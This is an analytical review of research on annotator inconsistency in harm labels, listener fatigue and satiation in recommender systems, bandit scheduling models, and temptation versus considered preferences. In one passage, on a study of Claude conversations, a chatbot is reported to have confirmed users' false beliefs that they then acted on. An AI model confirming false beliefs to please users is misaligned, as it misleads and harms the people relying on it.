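Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. If so, a developer's choice of which annotators to keep often determines whether a request is labeled harmful in the data.

Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the theme made little or no difference to the spread, which they interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. An annotator can therefore count as inconsistent without having changed an answer.

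But the prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues generated versions of each request ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, then chose a set in which 64% of prompts came from the middle three of eleven levels. Suppose an annotator rates five prompts about weapons 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from museum history to bomb-making. If this person's other ratings are equally spread out, the ratio will be about 1, even though every rating is sensible. Someone who rates all five above 90 but rates other themes low will look much more consistent.

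This could also explain why the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, since people who rate almost everything on a dangerous theme near 100 will have both high averages and little variation. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the difference as a bias towards permissive judgements among unstable annotators. Most annotators had ratios below 1, which suggests that their ratings did follow some pattern.

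The headline figure of 18.7% seems to combine the results of two opposite filters. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each of 150 prompts and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators flipped 17 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11, for a total of 28 (18.7%). Each filter removes half of the annotators, not just a few unreliable ones. The rate would probably be lower in a dataset with fewer borderline prompts.

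### Noise models and inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better noise models, such as ones that give each annotator their own error rate, would not be enough because the four categories need different treatment. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that weak preference. If they have no preference, there is none to learn, and if they are responding to the wording, the model may learn to respond to it too.

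Random non-attitudes narrow the margin without changing the winner, as do moods that favour each response equally often. Suppose 36% of annotators have stable preferences and three quarters of them favour A, while the rest flip a coin. A then wins 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 59% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry score gap shrinks from 1.10 among the stable annotators to 0.36 overall.

Averages can also be more stable than individual answers. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), outside raters read PRISM conversations and gave scores that differed from the original participants' by only 0.4 points on average. Raters who heard the same material as audio scored it about 7 points higher than the original participants. So averaging removed much of the variation between people, but not the effect of hearing the answer instead of reading it. Ghafouri and colleagues also make the general point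 that averaging does not remove systematic effects, but leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't fully explain annotators' inconsistencies, which remain among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. They add that inconsistency varies with wording and content, and that annotators' demographic and psychological traits barely predict it. This is good evidence against blaming a few bad annotators. But a generally careful person may still skim a greeting, so the link with content doesn't rule out inattention to particular items.

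Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted harm ratings significantly better when adapted to individual annotators. That wouldn't happen if the ratings were purely random, though some of the improvement could come from learning how each person uses the scale.

### What a low repeat rate can mean

Very different processes can produce the 68% repeat rate in the study of chatbot memory.

| What people are like | Calculation | Repeat rate |
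|---|---|---|
| Everyone favours one answer 80% of the time, with random errors | 0.8² + 0.2² | 68% |
| 36% always give the same answer and 64% flip a coin | 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 | 68% |
| Everyone answers without error, but 32% are in a different state that reverses their choice | 1 − 0.32 | 68% |

As with the anonymous choices between two dishes, a developer can't tell from the figure alone whether to collect more answers, find the people who have no preference or record the state. Achen's and Converse's explanations correspond roughly to the first two rows.

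Even a third answer wouldn't separate those two explanations. With two options, at least two of any three answers match, so either all three pairs of answers agree or exactly one does. An average pairwise rate of 68% therefore means that all three answers agree 52% of the time, whichever explanation is right. Separating the explanations requires longer records or a different kind of test.

A high repeat rate can also be misleading. People may remember their first answer, or always choose the option on the left. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may answer the same way every time, even if the developer meant something else. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), showing people an anchor, a reference value for their ratings, made the ratings more consistent in one of two setups, with mixed results in the other. The added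 consistency may come from the anchor rather than from better judgement.

The timing of the repeat matters too. If researchers offered someone pizza only after they had eaten pizza for lunch, the person might refuse every time. The repeat rate would be 100%, and the researchers could easily conclude that the person dislikes pizza.

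## Repetition and fatigue in recommender systems

Researchers rarely ask annotators the same question twice, but a music service can observe a listener's response each time it plays a familiar song. These responses are commonly used in weighted matrix factorisation, which sets the confidence that a user likes an item to 1 + αr after r plays. With α at 1, a song that someone played 50 times last spring and now always skips keeps a confidence of 51, while a new favourite with five plays gets 6.

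The rule assumes that each additional play makes it more certain that the listener likes the song. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) write in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* that academics and companies rely on this assumption but have seldom tested it. They examined about 11 million interactions between 40,600 users and 12,500 songs on the music service Deezer. They excluded songs that appeared in the first six months of the record so they could follow each song from a listener's first play.

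A play of at least 30 seconds counted as a listen, and anything shorter counted as a skip. For each number of earlier listens, the researchers estimated the chance that the next play would be a listen. They began with a weak assumption of even odds, equivalent to five imaginary listens and five imaginary skips. If 100 real plays included 70 listens and 30 skips, the estimate would be 75/110, or 68%.

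After the first listen, the chance of playing a song again rose with repetition, peaked at around ten listens and then declined. The estimates became less precise at high play counts because fewer people had played a song that often. People were also especially likely to keep listening when the gap since their last listen was about the length of one song, probably because they had the song on a loop. The chance peaked again at 24 hours.

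Sguerra and colleagues treat a rate near 50% as a sign of unreliable feedback, which can be misleading because the rate combines many people. If half of them always finish a song after 40 plays and the other half always skip it, the rate is 50% even though each person is perfectly predictable. Much of what the study calls uncertainty could therefore be lasting differences between people.

To test whether these patterns could improve recommendations, the researchers gave a play more weight in matrix factorisation if people usually listened at that play count and after that long a gap since the last play. For each user, they held back two songs the user had not played before and counted how many the system placed in its top ten.

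| Data | Best standard weighting | Best new weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 2.39% of held-back songs found | 2.47% |
| Last.fm | 3.43% | 3.51% |

On Deezer, the difference comes to about 34 extra songs out of 41,600. The best new weighting also differed between the two datasets, and the one that did best on Last.fm did slightly worse than the standard rule on Deezer. Statistical tests showed that the gains were too large to come from the random starting values used in training, but did not check whether the gains would recur with other listeners.

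The new weights still add something for every play, so they weaken the old assumption but don't reverse it. Because the held-back songs were new to their listeners, the test can't show when a service should play a song again.

### Does interest rise before it falls?

Psychologists call the early rise the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after encountering them a few times. Daniel Berlyne explained the later fall with two processes. Familiarity makes a song easier to follow, which increases enjoyment, but tedium builds up with repetition and eventually outweighs that benefit, so enjoyment follows an upside-down U.

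In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) looked for this curve in seven albums released on the same day. They followed 125,000 Deezer users who had encountered at least one of the albums' 124 songs 40 times within two months. Their fitted curve peaks at 12 exposures. For 30 rock albums that were at least 25 years old, interest only fell, as one would expect if most listeners already knew the songs.

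The early rise is very small, though. The fitted equation gives a 78.9% chance of listening at the second exposure, 79.5% at the twelfth and 74.8% at the fortieth. The real curve isn't symmetrical, so the equation may understate the rise, but these listeners liked the songs from the start and had little room to like them more.

A rise like the one in the later Deezer study could also occur without anyone's interest changing. Suppose half of listeners finish a song 90% of the time, half finish it 50% of the time, and anyone who skips it never plays it again. The listening rate is 70% on the first play, 76% on the second and 81% on the third, because the less interested people keep leaving. *Discovery Dynamics* avoids this problem by following the same pairs of listeners and songs through all 40 exposures. But it selects people by their later behavior, and those who encounter a song 40 times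 in two months probably include many whose interest grew.

In *Ex2Vec*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) grouped listeners' histories with new songs by the total number of exposures. At the first exposure, the listening rate was about 62% in all four groups. Interest then rose before falling in the three groups with the most exposures, but fell from the start in the group with 5 to 16. Growing interest is a reason to keep playing a song, so we would expect the groups with more exposures to show a rise even if most people never experience one.

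Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing how often people hear something. *Discovery Dynamics* cites an analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles that found an inverted U overall, although the fitted curve for sound was U-shaped. A separate review found that 50 of 57 music studies were compatible with an inverted U, but it counted studies that found only a rise or only a fall as compatible, so nearly any steady trend would qualify. The evidence that people tire of songs is therefore better than the evidence that they first grow to like them.

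The *Ex2Vec* model allows repetition to either raise or lower a user's interest in a song. It gives each user and each song a position, and interest is highest when the two are a moderate distance apart. Each play brings the song closer to that user, and this effect fades with time. An unfamiliar song starts far away, so the first plays raise interest. Once the song is closer than the ideal distance, more plays lower interest, and a break lets it recover as the song moves away again.

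In *Novelty Learning via Collaborative Proximity Filtering*, Kumar and Schrater (2016) had already described this pattern of rising interest, boredom and partial recovery. They treated boredom as a state that a recommender can't observe, because bored people often give no feedback before they leave. Their system groups songs that people play close together into "tastes", then learns when each user tends to move from one taste to another.

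### Tiring of similar items

People can lose interest in a new video if it resembles the last few they watched. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation*, found evidence of this on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. As people watched more videos in one category, they became less likely to watch the next one in that category. The drop was steeper than for videos from other categories shown at about the same time, so general tiredness with the app doesn't fully explain it.

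Their system, FRec, compares each candidate video with those the user watched recently. Categories are too coarse for this, since a video of a panda eating bamboo and one about renting pandas to foreign zoos can share a category but have little else in common. FRec instead estimates several interests for each user and measures how similar two videos are with respect to each interest. A network turns these similarities into a fatigue score, which the system subtracts from the candidate's predicted appeal.

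Viewing histories don't come with fatigue labels, so Li and colleagues made artificial histories by replacing some recent videos with copies of the candidate, and trained the network to give these histories higher fatigue scores. This assumes that repetition always increases fatigue, so the score can't represent a song that people like more on the fifth play. The assumption also suits some services better than others. Removing this part of the training reduced performance the most on Kuaishou but not on the shopping site Taobao, where people often look at the same product several times before buying it.

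FRec predicted choices better than 13 earlier models on Taobao and 12 on Kuaishou. On a dataset of 38 million Kuaishou users, it ranked a video that someone clicked above one they ignored 74.1% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the best earlier model.

Li and colleagues also ran a seven-day experiment on the live app with millions of users, comparing FRec with a strong system that had no fatigue score. With FRec, time on the app rose by 0.300%, the number of videos played by 0.466% and the number of categories watched by 0.408%. For someone who uses the app for an hour a day, that is about 11 more seconds. Such gains can matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, but more time on an app doesn't necessarily mean more enjoyment. FRec also differed from the other system in other ways, so the fatigue score may not account for all of the gains.

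People who had just watched many similar videos were more likely to watch another one if FRec had recommended it. Li and colleagues call this strong evidence that FRec reduces fatigue, but selection could also explain it. FRec holds back similar videos from people it predicts are tired of them, so those who still receive them are probably keener than average. The viewing rate would then rise even if nobody had become less tired.

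### How much novelty people want

People can tire of unfamiliar things as well as repetition, so showing them more novelty may not always help. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) studied when more novelty stops helping. They ran four recommendation methods on old records from the film site MovieLens and the music site Last.fm, and sorted the resulting lists by how varied they were. They measured benefit mainly by whether a list contained the item the user chose next.

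On Last.fm, a standard matrix factorisation method did steadily worse as its lists became more varied, while a neural network improved at first and then levelled off. Variety had less effect on MovieLens. Users with short histories stopped benefiting at a lower level of variety than others, and Ayiku and colleagues conclude that services should adjust the amount of novelty to each person.

The study provides weak support for that advice, though it may still be good. No user saw the lists, so the lists couldn't have tired anyone. A varied list may miss a user's next choice simply because the method has little data on that user. The measure of saturation is also biased toward finding early saturation in people with short histories. A user counts as saturated at the first level of variety where their success rate fails to rise, so someone whose next choice never appears in a list has a rate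 of zero throughout and counts as saturated at once. This can easily happen by chance when there are only a few choices to predict.

### Planning for songs that recover

A music service that accounted for satiation would decide when to recommend each song again. Researchers study this as a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and observes the reward only from the one it picked. In the standard version, each option has a fixed average reward, so the best policy is to find the option with the highest average and always choose it.

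In their "rebounding bandits", Leqi and colleagues replace the fixed average with satiation that builds up and fades:

reward from a song = b − λs

new s = γ(s + u) + random noise

Here b is the song's value when fresh, s is the current satiation, and λ is how much each unit of satiation reduces enjoyment. The value of u is 1 if the system has just played the song and 0 otherwise. As in Baucells and Sarin's economic model, γ is the share of satiation that lasts into the next period. Unlike theirs, this model does not include habit, and enjoyment falls linearly as satiation rises. The noise covers everything else that affects satiation, such as hearing the song in a shop. The system can't observe s directly, and it learns nothing about s while it isn't playing the song.

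In the two-song example, song A has b = 3, γ = 0.5, λ = 3 and no noise, and song B has a fixed value of 1.8. If the service plays A four times in a row, the listener's rewards are 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Their average is 1.4, below B's 1.8, so a standard bandit method that tested each song four times would drop A and play only B from then on. Longer testing would make the estimate for A worse, since the average over ten plays in a row is 0.6. *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (2026) describes the same general problem, in which standard methods keep losing reward because their estimates average over hidden states.

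Dropping A is a mistake, as the long-run averages show.

| Schedule | Enjoyment from A each time | Average per period |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | – | 1.80 |
| Alternate A and B | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| A every third period | 2.57 | 2.06 |
| A every fourth period | 2.80 | 2.05 |

If A is played every g periods, its satiation at each play settles at γ^g / (1 − γ^g). For g = 3, that is 0.125/0.875 = 0.14, so A gives 3 − 3 × 0.14 = 2.57. Adding two plays of B and dividing by three gives an average of 2.06 per period.

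The listener in the example alternates because A is worth 2 when its turn comes and B is worth only 1.8. But under alternation, each play of A reduces enjoyment of the next play of A by 0.75, of the one after by 0.19, and by 1 in total across all later plays. The listener therefore gives up 1 unit of future enjoyment to gain 0.2 now. A listener who plays A every third period gains 0.77 each time and loses 0.43 later, a net gain of 0.34.

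### When choosing the best option now is good enough

A greedy policy always picks the option that is best at the moment. Leqi and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal if every item has the same b, λ and γ and there is no noise. With ten identical songs, it plays them in rotation. The song that has rested longest is always the most enjoyable, and playing it also gives the others more time to recover, so immediate and future enjoyment don't conflict. In this case, a service doesn't need to know how fast people tire of songs.

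When the songs differ, the greedy policy can return to the best one too soon. In the two-song example, it alternates and gets 92% of what the better schedule gives. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2021) shows that the greedy policy can do far worse. Suppose one song is worth 1 after a rest but only 0.01 if repeated, and the alternative is silence, worth 0. The greedy policy never chooses silence, so it collects 1.99 over 100 periods, while alternating between the song and silence collects 50.

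This example depends on the song recovering suddenly after one period of rest. Laforgue and colleagues cite an earlier result that the greedy policy gets at least half of the best possible total if each extra period of rest adds no more than the one before. So a service that doesn't plan ahead may lose little if its items recover quickly at first and then more slowly.

Planning the whole schedule is much harder than picking the next song. Laforgue and colleagues prove that finding the best schedule in their model is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. With five songs and 30 periods, there are about 10²¹ possible schedules. Leqi and colleagues found the best one for a simulated case in 1,610 seconds. They then tried planning one shorter window at a time, following each plan before making the next. With windows of up to 15 periods, this took less than two seconds and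 gave a similar total.

For the two songs, a window of three is enough. From a fresh start, the best three-period plan is A, B, A. After that, the best plan is always B, B, A, so A plays every third period. A window of two never does better than alternating, because it is too short to include the benefit of a second period of rest.

### Learning how fast people tire

So far we have assumed that b, λ and γ are known. Leqi and colleagues propose an algorithm for learning them, called Explore-Estimate-Plan. It plays each song many times in a row, estimates the three numbers, and then uses them to plan ahead.

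The same four plays that misled the standard method are enough to work out the model's parameters for song A. Enjoyment on the four plays was 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625 below its level on the first. In the model, each drop equals γ times the previous drop plus a constant, λγ. The first drop is zero, so the second gives λγ = 1.5. The third gives 2.25 = γ × 1.5 + 1.5, so γ = 0.5 and λ = 3. The fourth confirms these values, since 0.5 × 2.25 + 1.5 = 2.625. When the data are noisy, the algorithm instead fits a line through many pairs of consecutive drops.

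Leqi and colleagues measure the algorithm's performance by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with a benchmark. They prove that, for K songs and T periods, regret grows no faster than √K × T^(2/3) × log T, up to a constant factor. This is slower than T, so the average loss per period shrinks towards zero. If we ignore the logarithm, using the algorithm for 1,000 times as long cuts the bound on the average loss per period to a tenth.

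The benchmark is rather lenient because it divides time into windows and starts each one with the listener as satiated as the algorithm left them. If an algorithm wears out a listener's favourite song by the end of one window, the benchmark also starts the next window with that song worn out.

In simulations with five items, estimation errors shrank as expected, and regret grew at about the predicted rate over 60 to 400 periods. But the simulated listeners followed the model exactly. The method also assumes that the first play reveals b without error and that the service can measure a listener's enjoyment as a number, whereas a music service can usually detect only whether someone skipped.

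Exploration would also be unpleasant for real listeners. With 400 periods and five songs, the algorithm plays each song about eleven times in a row. Over those plays, song A would give the listener 6 units of enjoyment, compared with 19.8 from song B. Most listeners would stop listening long before the algorithm had finished learning.

*Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to avoid a separate exploration phase in a related model. The algorithm divides time into blocks, chooses a sequence of actions for each block, and updates its estimates after every one. It favours sequences that could be very good given the uncertainty in its estimates, so it explores and earns reward at the same time. This works because the effect of each action fades. With γ at 0.5, for example, only 0.1% of an action's effect remains after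 ten periods, so the algorithm can ignore older history with little error.

They prove that regret over T periods grows roughly as √T, compared with T^(2/3) in the same model for an earlier method that explores first. Over a million periods, those terms are 1,000 and 10,000. Their model also lets one choice affect the value of many related ones. Leqi and colleagues left this out, although they note that a diner who is sick of one pizzeria will probably avoid the others too.

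### Rival models of repetition

Researchers have proposed several other rules for how rewards change with use. They make different predictions about how much a break helps.

| What the reward depends on | During a run of plays | After a short break | After a long rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plays so far | Changes with each play | No recovery | No recovery |
| Time since the last play | Same from the second play on | Same after one play or ten | Recovers |
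| Time since the last switch to or from the song | Falls with each play | Same after one play or ten | Recovers, possibly in cycles |
| Built-up satiation | Falls by less and less | Lower after ten plays than after one | Recovers |

*Recovering Bandits* (2019) assumes that an item's reward depends on the time since it was last played, and estimates the shape of the recovery from data. *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) makes a similar assumption and also assumes that a longer rest never makes an item less rewarding. These models track only one number per item, but they can't represent someone tiring gradually. Once a person has played a song twice in a row, the third play and the tenth are worth the same. Laforgue and colleagues fix this by also counting how long the current run has lasted.

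In their model, a single break resets the run, whether it follows one play or ten. In the satiation model, the song's value after a break depends on how many plays came before it. Song A is worth 2.25 after one play and one period of rest, but only 1.50 after ten plays and the same rest. A service could test this by playing a song many times in a row for some listeners and once for others, then resting it for the same time in both groups.

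No single rule for fatigue is likely to fit everything, because people recover from macaroni and cheese much faster than from a song chorus. Over a month, the number of plays might predict interest in the song well, while the time since someone last ate macaroni would be more useful for predicting interest in the dish.

The 24-hour peak on Deezer doesn't fit a rule in which longer rests always help, because people were less likely to keep listening after somewhat longer gaps. The model from Laforgue and colleagues can represent such a peak, since it lets interest rise and fall as the rest gets longer. But the peak may have little to do with rest. Someone who plays a song on the way to work every morning also leaves 24 hours between plays, and would want it at that hour even if they had heard it the previous evening.

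### What logs can't show

To estimate how fast people recover, a service needs records with different gaps between plays, but often the recommender set those gaps. Suppose a service has alternated songs A and B for months, and an analyst has only the most recent records, in which A is worth 2 every time. A song that is worth 3 when fresh and causes satiation would produce this record, but so would a song that is always worth 2, however often it is played. More months of alternation would not help the analyst tell which explanation is right. If A's value is constant, the service should play it all the time, and the listener would get 2 per period, but if A causes satiation, the same policy would bring the listener's enjoyment down to zero.

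Varied gaps help only if they vary for reasons unrelated to what the listener wants. A recommender that rests a song after several skips creates long gaps for people who are already bored with it. If some of them are still bored when the song returns, rest will appear to reduce interest. Similarly, a recommender that repeats songs while people enjoy them creates short gaps for the keenest listeners, which hides satiation. Researchers often treat widening gaps between plays as a sign of boredom, but in the bandit models a longer gap reduces boredom. Both can be true, and researchers can't distinguish the two effects using a log that contains only plays.

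The Deezer records contain the user, the song, the time and whether the user skipped, but not whether the listener or the service picked the song, which would be useful to know. They also leave out the songs that a listener saw and ignored. Logs of impressions, meaning the items a service put on the screen, can show whether a listener passed over a song or was never shown it.

It is still hard to tell what ignoring an item means. *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems* (Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 papers and found no agreement on whether it signals dislike, indifference or even liking. Someone who ignores a favourite song may be tired of it, may have wanted something else first, or may not have scrolled far enough to see it. Some datasets also don't link each click to the list in which the item appeared, so an analyst can't tell what the person chose it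 over.

The most direct solution is to randomise the order. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked paid participants to read comics from five series and rate each from 1 to 9. They randomly assigned some participants to one of two fixed orders, which contained each series equally often. For one series, the average rating differed by 0.57 points between the two orders (95% confidence interval: 0.30 to 0.84), even though the sessions lasted less than half an hour.

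A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and fixed tastes can't explain it because the participants didn't choose the order. But something other than satiation could have caused it. People may rate a comic more generously after a bad one, or give lower ratings to everything near the end of a session. The researchers chose comics partly because most people have no strong opinions about them, so the effect may be smaller for music that people already love.

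Companies can run such experiments on a much larger scale. The language-learning company Duolingo has released 200 million records, covering 35 days, from a bandit system that chooses practice reminders and allows for a reminder regaining its effect after it hasn't been used for a while. The records include the wording of each reminder and whether the user responded within two hours. Reminders are useful for studying fatigue because the company decides when to send them and people can't replay one they like. But an analyst would need to know how the algorithm chose each reminder before treating the gaps between repeats as random.

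Even a randomised comparison of two recommenders can give the wrong answer. Zheng and Zhao (2025), at the games company Roblox, warn in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that these tests are often biased towards the existing system. A new system in a small test group learns mostly from data that the old one shaped. If the old system rarely waited more than a day before repeating a song, the new one would have little evidence about the effect of waiting a week, and its advantage might appear only after a full launch. The small gains from FRec on Kuaishou could therefore understate the benefit of modelling fatigue, although the week-long test was also too short to show whether users would tire of the new recommendations.

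## Which temporary preferences a system should serve

A system that could predict every change in what people want would still have to decide which wants to satisfy. Suppose one person is bored with a favourite song, and another is hungry and ordering dinner. A third is in bed at 1 a.m. and wants to keep scrolling through social media, and a fourth is furious with their sister and asks a chatbot to write a message to her. Each may want something different tomorrow, and a system could judge these wants by at least four standards.

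| Case | Present want | Most enjoyment over time | What they endorse on reflection | What they chose in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Another song | Another song | Another song | Usually nothing |
| Hunger | A huge dinner | A smaller dinner | Dinner | A meal planned after lunch |
| Feed at 1 a.m. | More videos | Probably sleep | Often sleep | A limit set at noon |
| Anger | Send it tonight | Often wait | Depends on the grievance | Usually nothing |

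The standards lead to the same result for the song, so the service can play something else. They lead to nearly the same result for dinner. Hunger is a good reason to eat, and the likely mistake is ordering too much, because hungry people underestimate how much their appetite will fall (projection bias). Someone who planned the meal just after lunch may have planned too little food, so an earlier choice isn't always wiser than a later one.

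The standards conflict over the feed and can also conflict over anger. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) distinguishes what people choose from what they would choose with good information, more options and enough self-control. It gives the example of people who deplore the angry tone of online debate but still engage with posts that provoke outrage.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found very rare cases in which people sent messages it had drafted, including in family confrontations, and immediately regretted them. But anger can also help people, since someone who has put up with mistreatment for years may complain only when furious. A chatbot that always favoured what a person wants when calm would sometimes help keep them quiet about mistreatment.

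Regret is an unreliable test too. Sharma and colleagues also found people who had acted on false beliefs that the chatbot had confirmed, and most still held those beliefs. People can endorse a choice on reflection because they are still affected by whatever distorted it.

### Can a habit be a rational choice?

Becker and Murphy's theory gives a reason to respect even a strong craving. A new runner may put up with unpleasant early runs because each one makes the next more appealing. A coffee drinker may expect to become dependent and decide that the pleasure is worth it. If people foresee the effects of their habits, they have already taken their cravings into account, and a system has no reason to overrule them.

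Models of self-control problems add temptation. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, combine it with habit:

next period's habit = ρ × (current habit + current use)

value when choosing = value judged in advance + γ × current use

Here ρ sets how much of the habit lasts, and γ is the extra pull of the app at the moment of choice. If γ is zero and people fully take their habits into account, the model becomes Becker and Murphy's theory. In that theory, people start cutting back before a price rise and never pay to restrict their own future choices.

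Allcott and colleagues tested both predictions in 2020 on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers told a random quarter of participants, three weeks ahead, that they would be paid $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over a three-week period. Separately, the researchers let a random 60% set daily time limits that usually couldn't be overridden immediately.

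The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, as expected if people had partly lost a habit. Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately, so they seem to have known about the habit. But they seem not to have acted on that knowledge, because before the payments began they cut back by only 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully take habits into account, and possibly not at all.

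The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Without being paid to, 78% of participants set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Their willingness to restrict themselves, and to pay for it, is hard to explain without temptation.

People kept their limits for 12 weeks, and demand for limits was higher among those who reported more signs of addiction. Neither fact fits well with the idea that people set limits to please the researchers, who encouraged them to do so.

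The researchers estimate that without self-control problems, people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, or 31% less. This reduction is more than double the direct effect of the limits because using an app less today also weakens tomorrow's habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. The participants had also chosen to join the study, which took place early in the pandemic.

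In *Digital addiction*, a later policy paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) emphasise how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. A service that assumed every late-night user was giving in to temptation would often be wrong.

Allcott and colleagues estimate the average loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform can be worth $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to its users, so people can use something too much and still be better off with it than without it. The payments slightly improved an overall measure of well-being, mainly through better concentration, but had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

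Habit alone doesn't necessarily make people worse off. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it when it's there. A feature that is merely engaging makes people want to allow themselves more time with it. Both kinds of feature increase time on the app, so a company can't tell them apart by that measure alone.

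### When more engagement means less welfare

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a company that cared only about its users' welfare could still harm them by maximising engagement. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

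In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and only the considered side's judgement counts as welfare. The user looks at one item after another. Each item is worth v on average to the considered side while it remains interested, and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the considered side stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, later items are worth nothing to it. But after each item there is also a probability p that the impulsive side goes straight on to the next, whatever the considered side wants. The averages for a session are

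length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the considered side wanted. The second covers any items after that, each of which makes the user worse off by W. If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the considered side wants ten items on average.

| Impulsive pull (p) | Average session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 items | 9 |
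| 0.8 | 14 items | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 items | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 items | 0 |
| Above 0.909 | The user quits | 0 |

A company that raised p and tracked session length would see sessions get steadily longer until the user suddenly left. The setting with the longest sessions gives users no net benefit.

Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. If p is zero and better content raises q to 0.95, the average session is again 20 items, but welfare is 20. The company can't distinguish these cases by session length. Temptation and quality often change together, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises by 0.4 × p. Welfare then climbs from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, before falling to zero at about 0.93, so removing everything tempting would also be a mistake.

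In this model, the considered side gets satiated, and this does no harm. When p is zero, a satiated user leaves, and longer sessions do mean more welfare. The harm comes from continuing after the content has stopped being worthwhile. Unlike satiation, which changes what is good for a person, temptation changes what they do without making it better for them. A listener who loves a song doesn't want to stop their future, bored self from skipping it, but a person who sets a limit at noon does want to stop themselves from continuing past it in bed at 1 a.m.

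Satiated people can still choose badly over time, as the two-song listener does by returning to song A too soon. The listener's only mistake is ignoring how this choice reduces later enjoyment. They are right about which song is more enjoyable at the moment.

A company needs more than engagement data to distinguish how enriching an item is from how tempting it is. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) proposes estimating both from people's behaviour and their explicit feedback, including feedback about what else they could be doing. Serving users well need not reduce engagement much. Besbes and Kanoria (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, show that in their model, a sufficiently patient company can get close to the best possible result for both engagement and users by showing riskier items that a user might love alongside popular ones.

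### Letting people steer

Users could try to train the system themselves by refusing tempting content. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how hard this is when a person's considered side decides whether to start something and their impulsive side decides how long it lasts. Suppose someone wants calm music while working, but listens to it for only 10 minutes at a time and to a favourite singer for 30. A system that maximises listening time will recommend the singer unless the person rejects the singer's songs more than two thirds of the time.

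With those refusals, the listener gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later, so only people who look far enough ahead will find them worthwhile. Shirali proves that a small signal that takes extra effort, such as an extra click to show strong disinterest, can make steering much easier. The same listener may want the singer that evening, so the system must also avoid treating the refusals as a lasting dislike.

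A system can also ask people what they want before they start scrolling. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred feeds based on an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. When they filled in a structured form instead, the result was almost even, at 33% to 28%, so how a system asks may matter a lot.

What people say they want can differ sharply from what they click. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that feeds arranged by young adults were less similar to an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds were. Participants said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. They may have given in to temptation when they clicked, or their answers may have been the ones that sounded respectable.

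*Compass* (2026) lets people say what they want more or less of while they are watching, when temptation is strongest. Its field study compared groups of only eight and seven people, so it can't show whether this works better than asking beforehand.

Companies also have a financial reason not to ask. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that when Meta tested partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

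### Systems that create the wants they serve

The system described so far only responds to people's states, but a system that has learned what triggers a craving can also trigger one.

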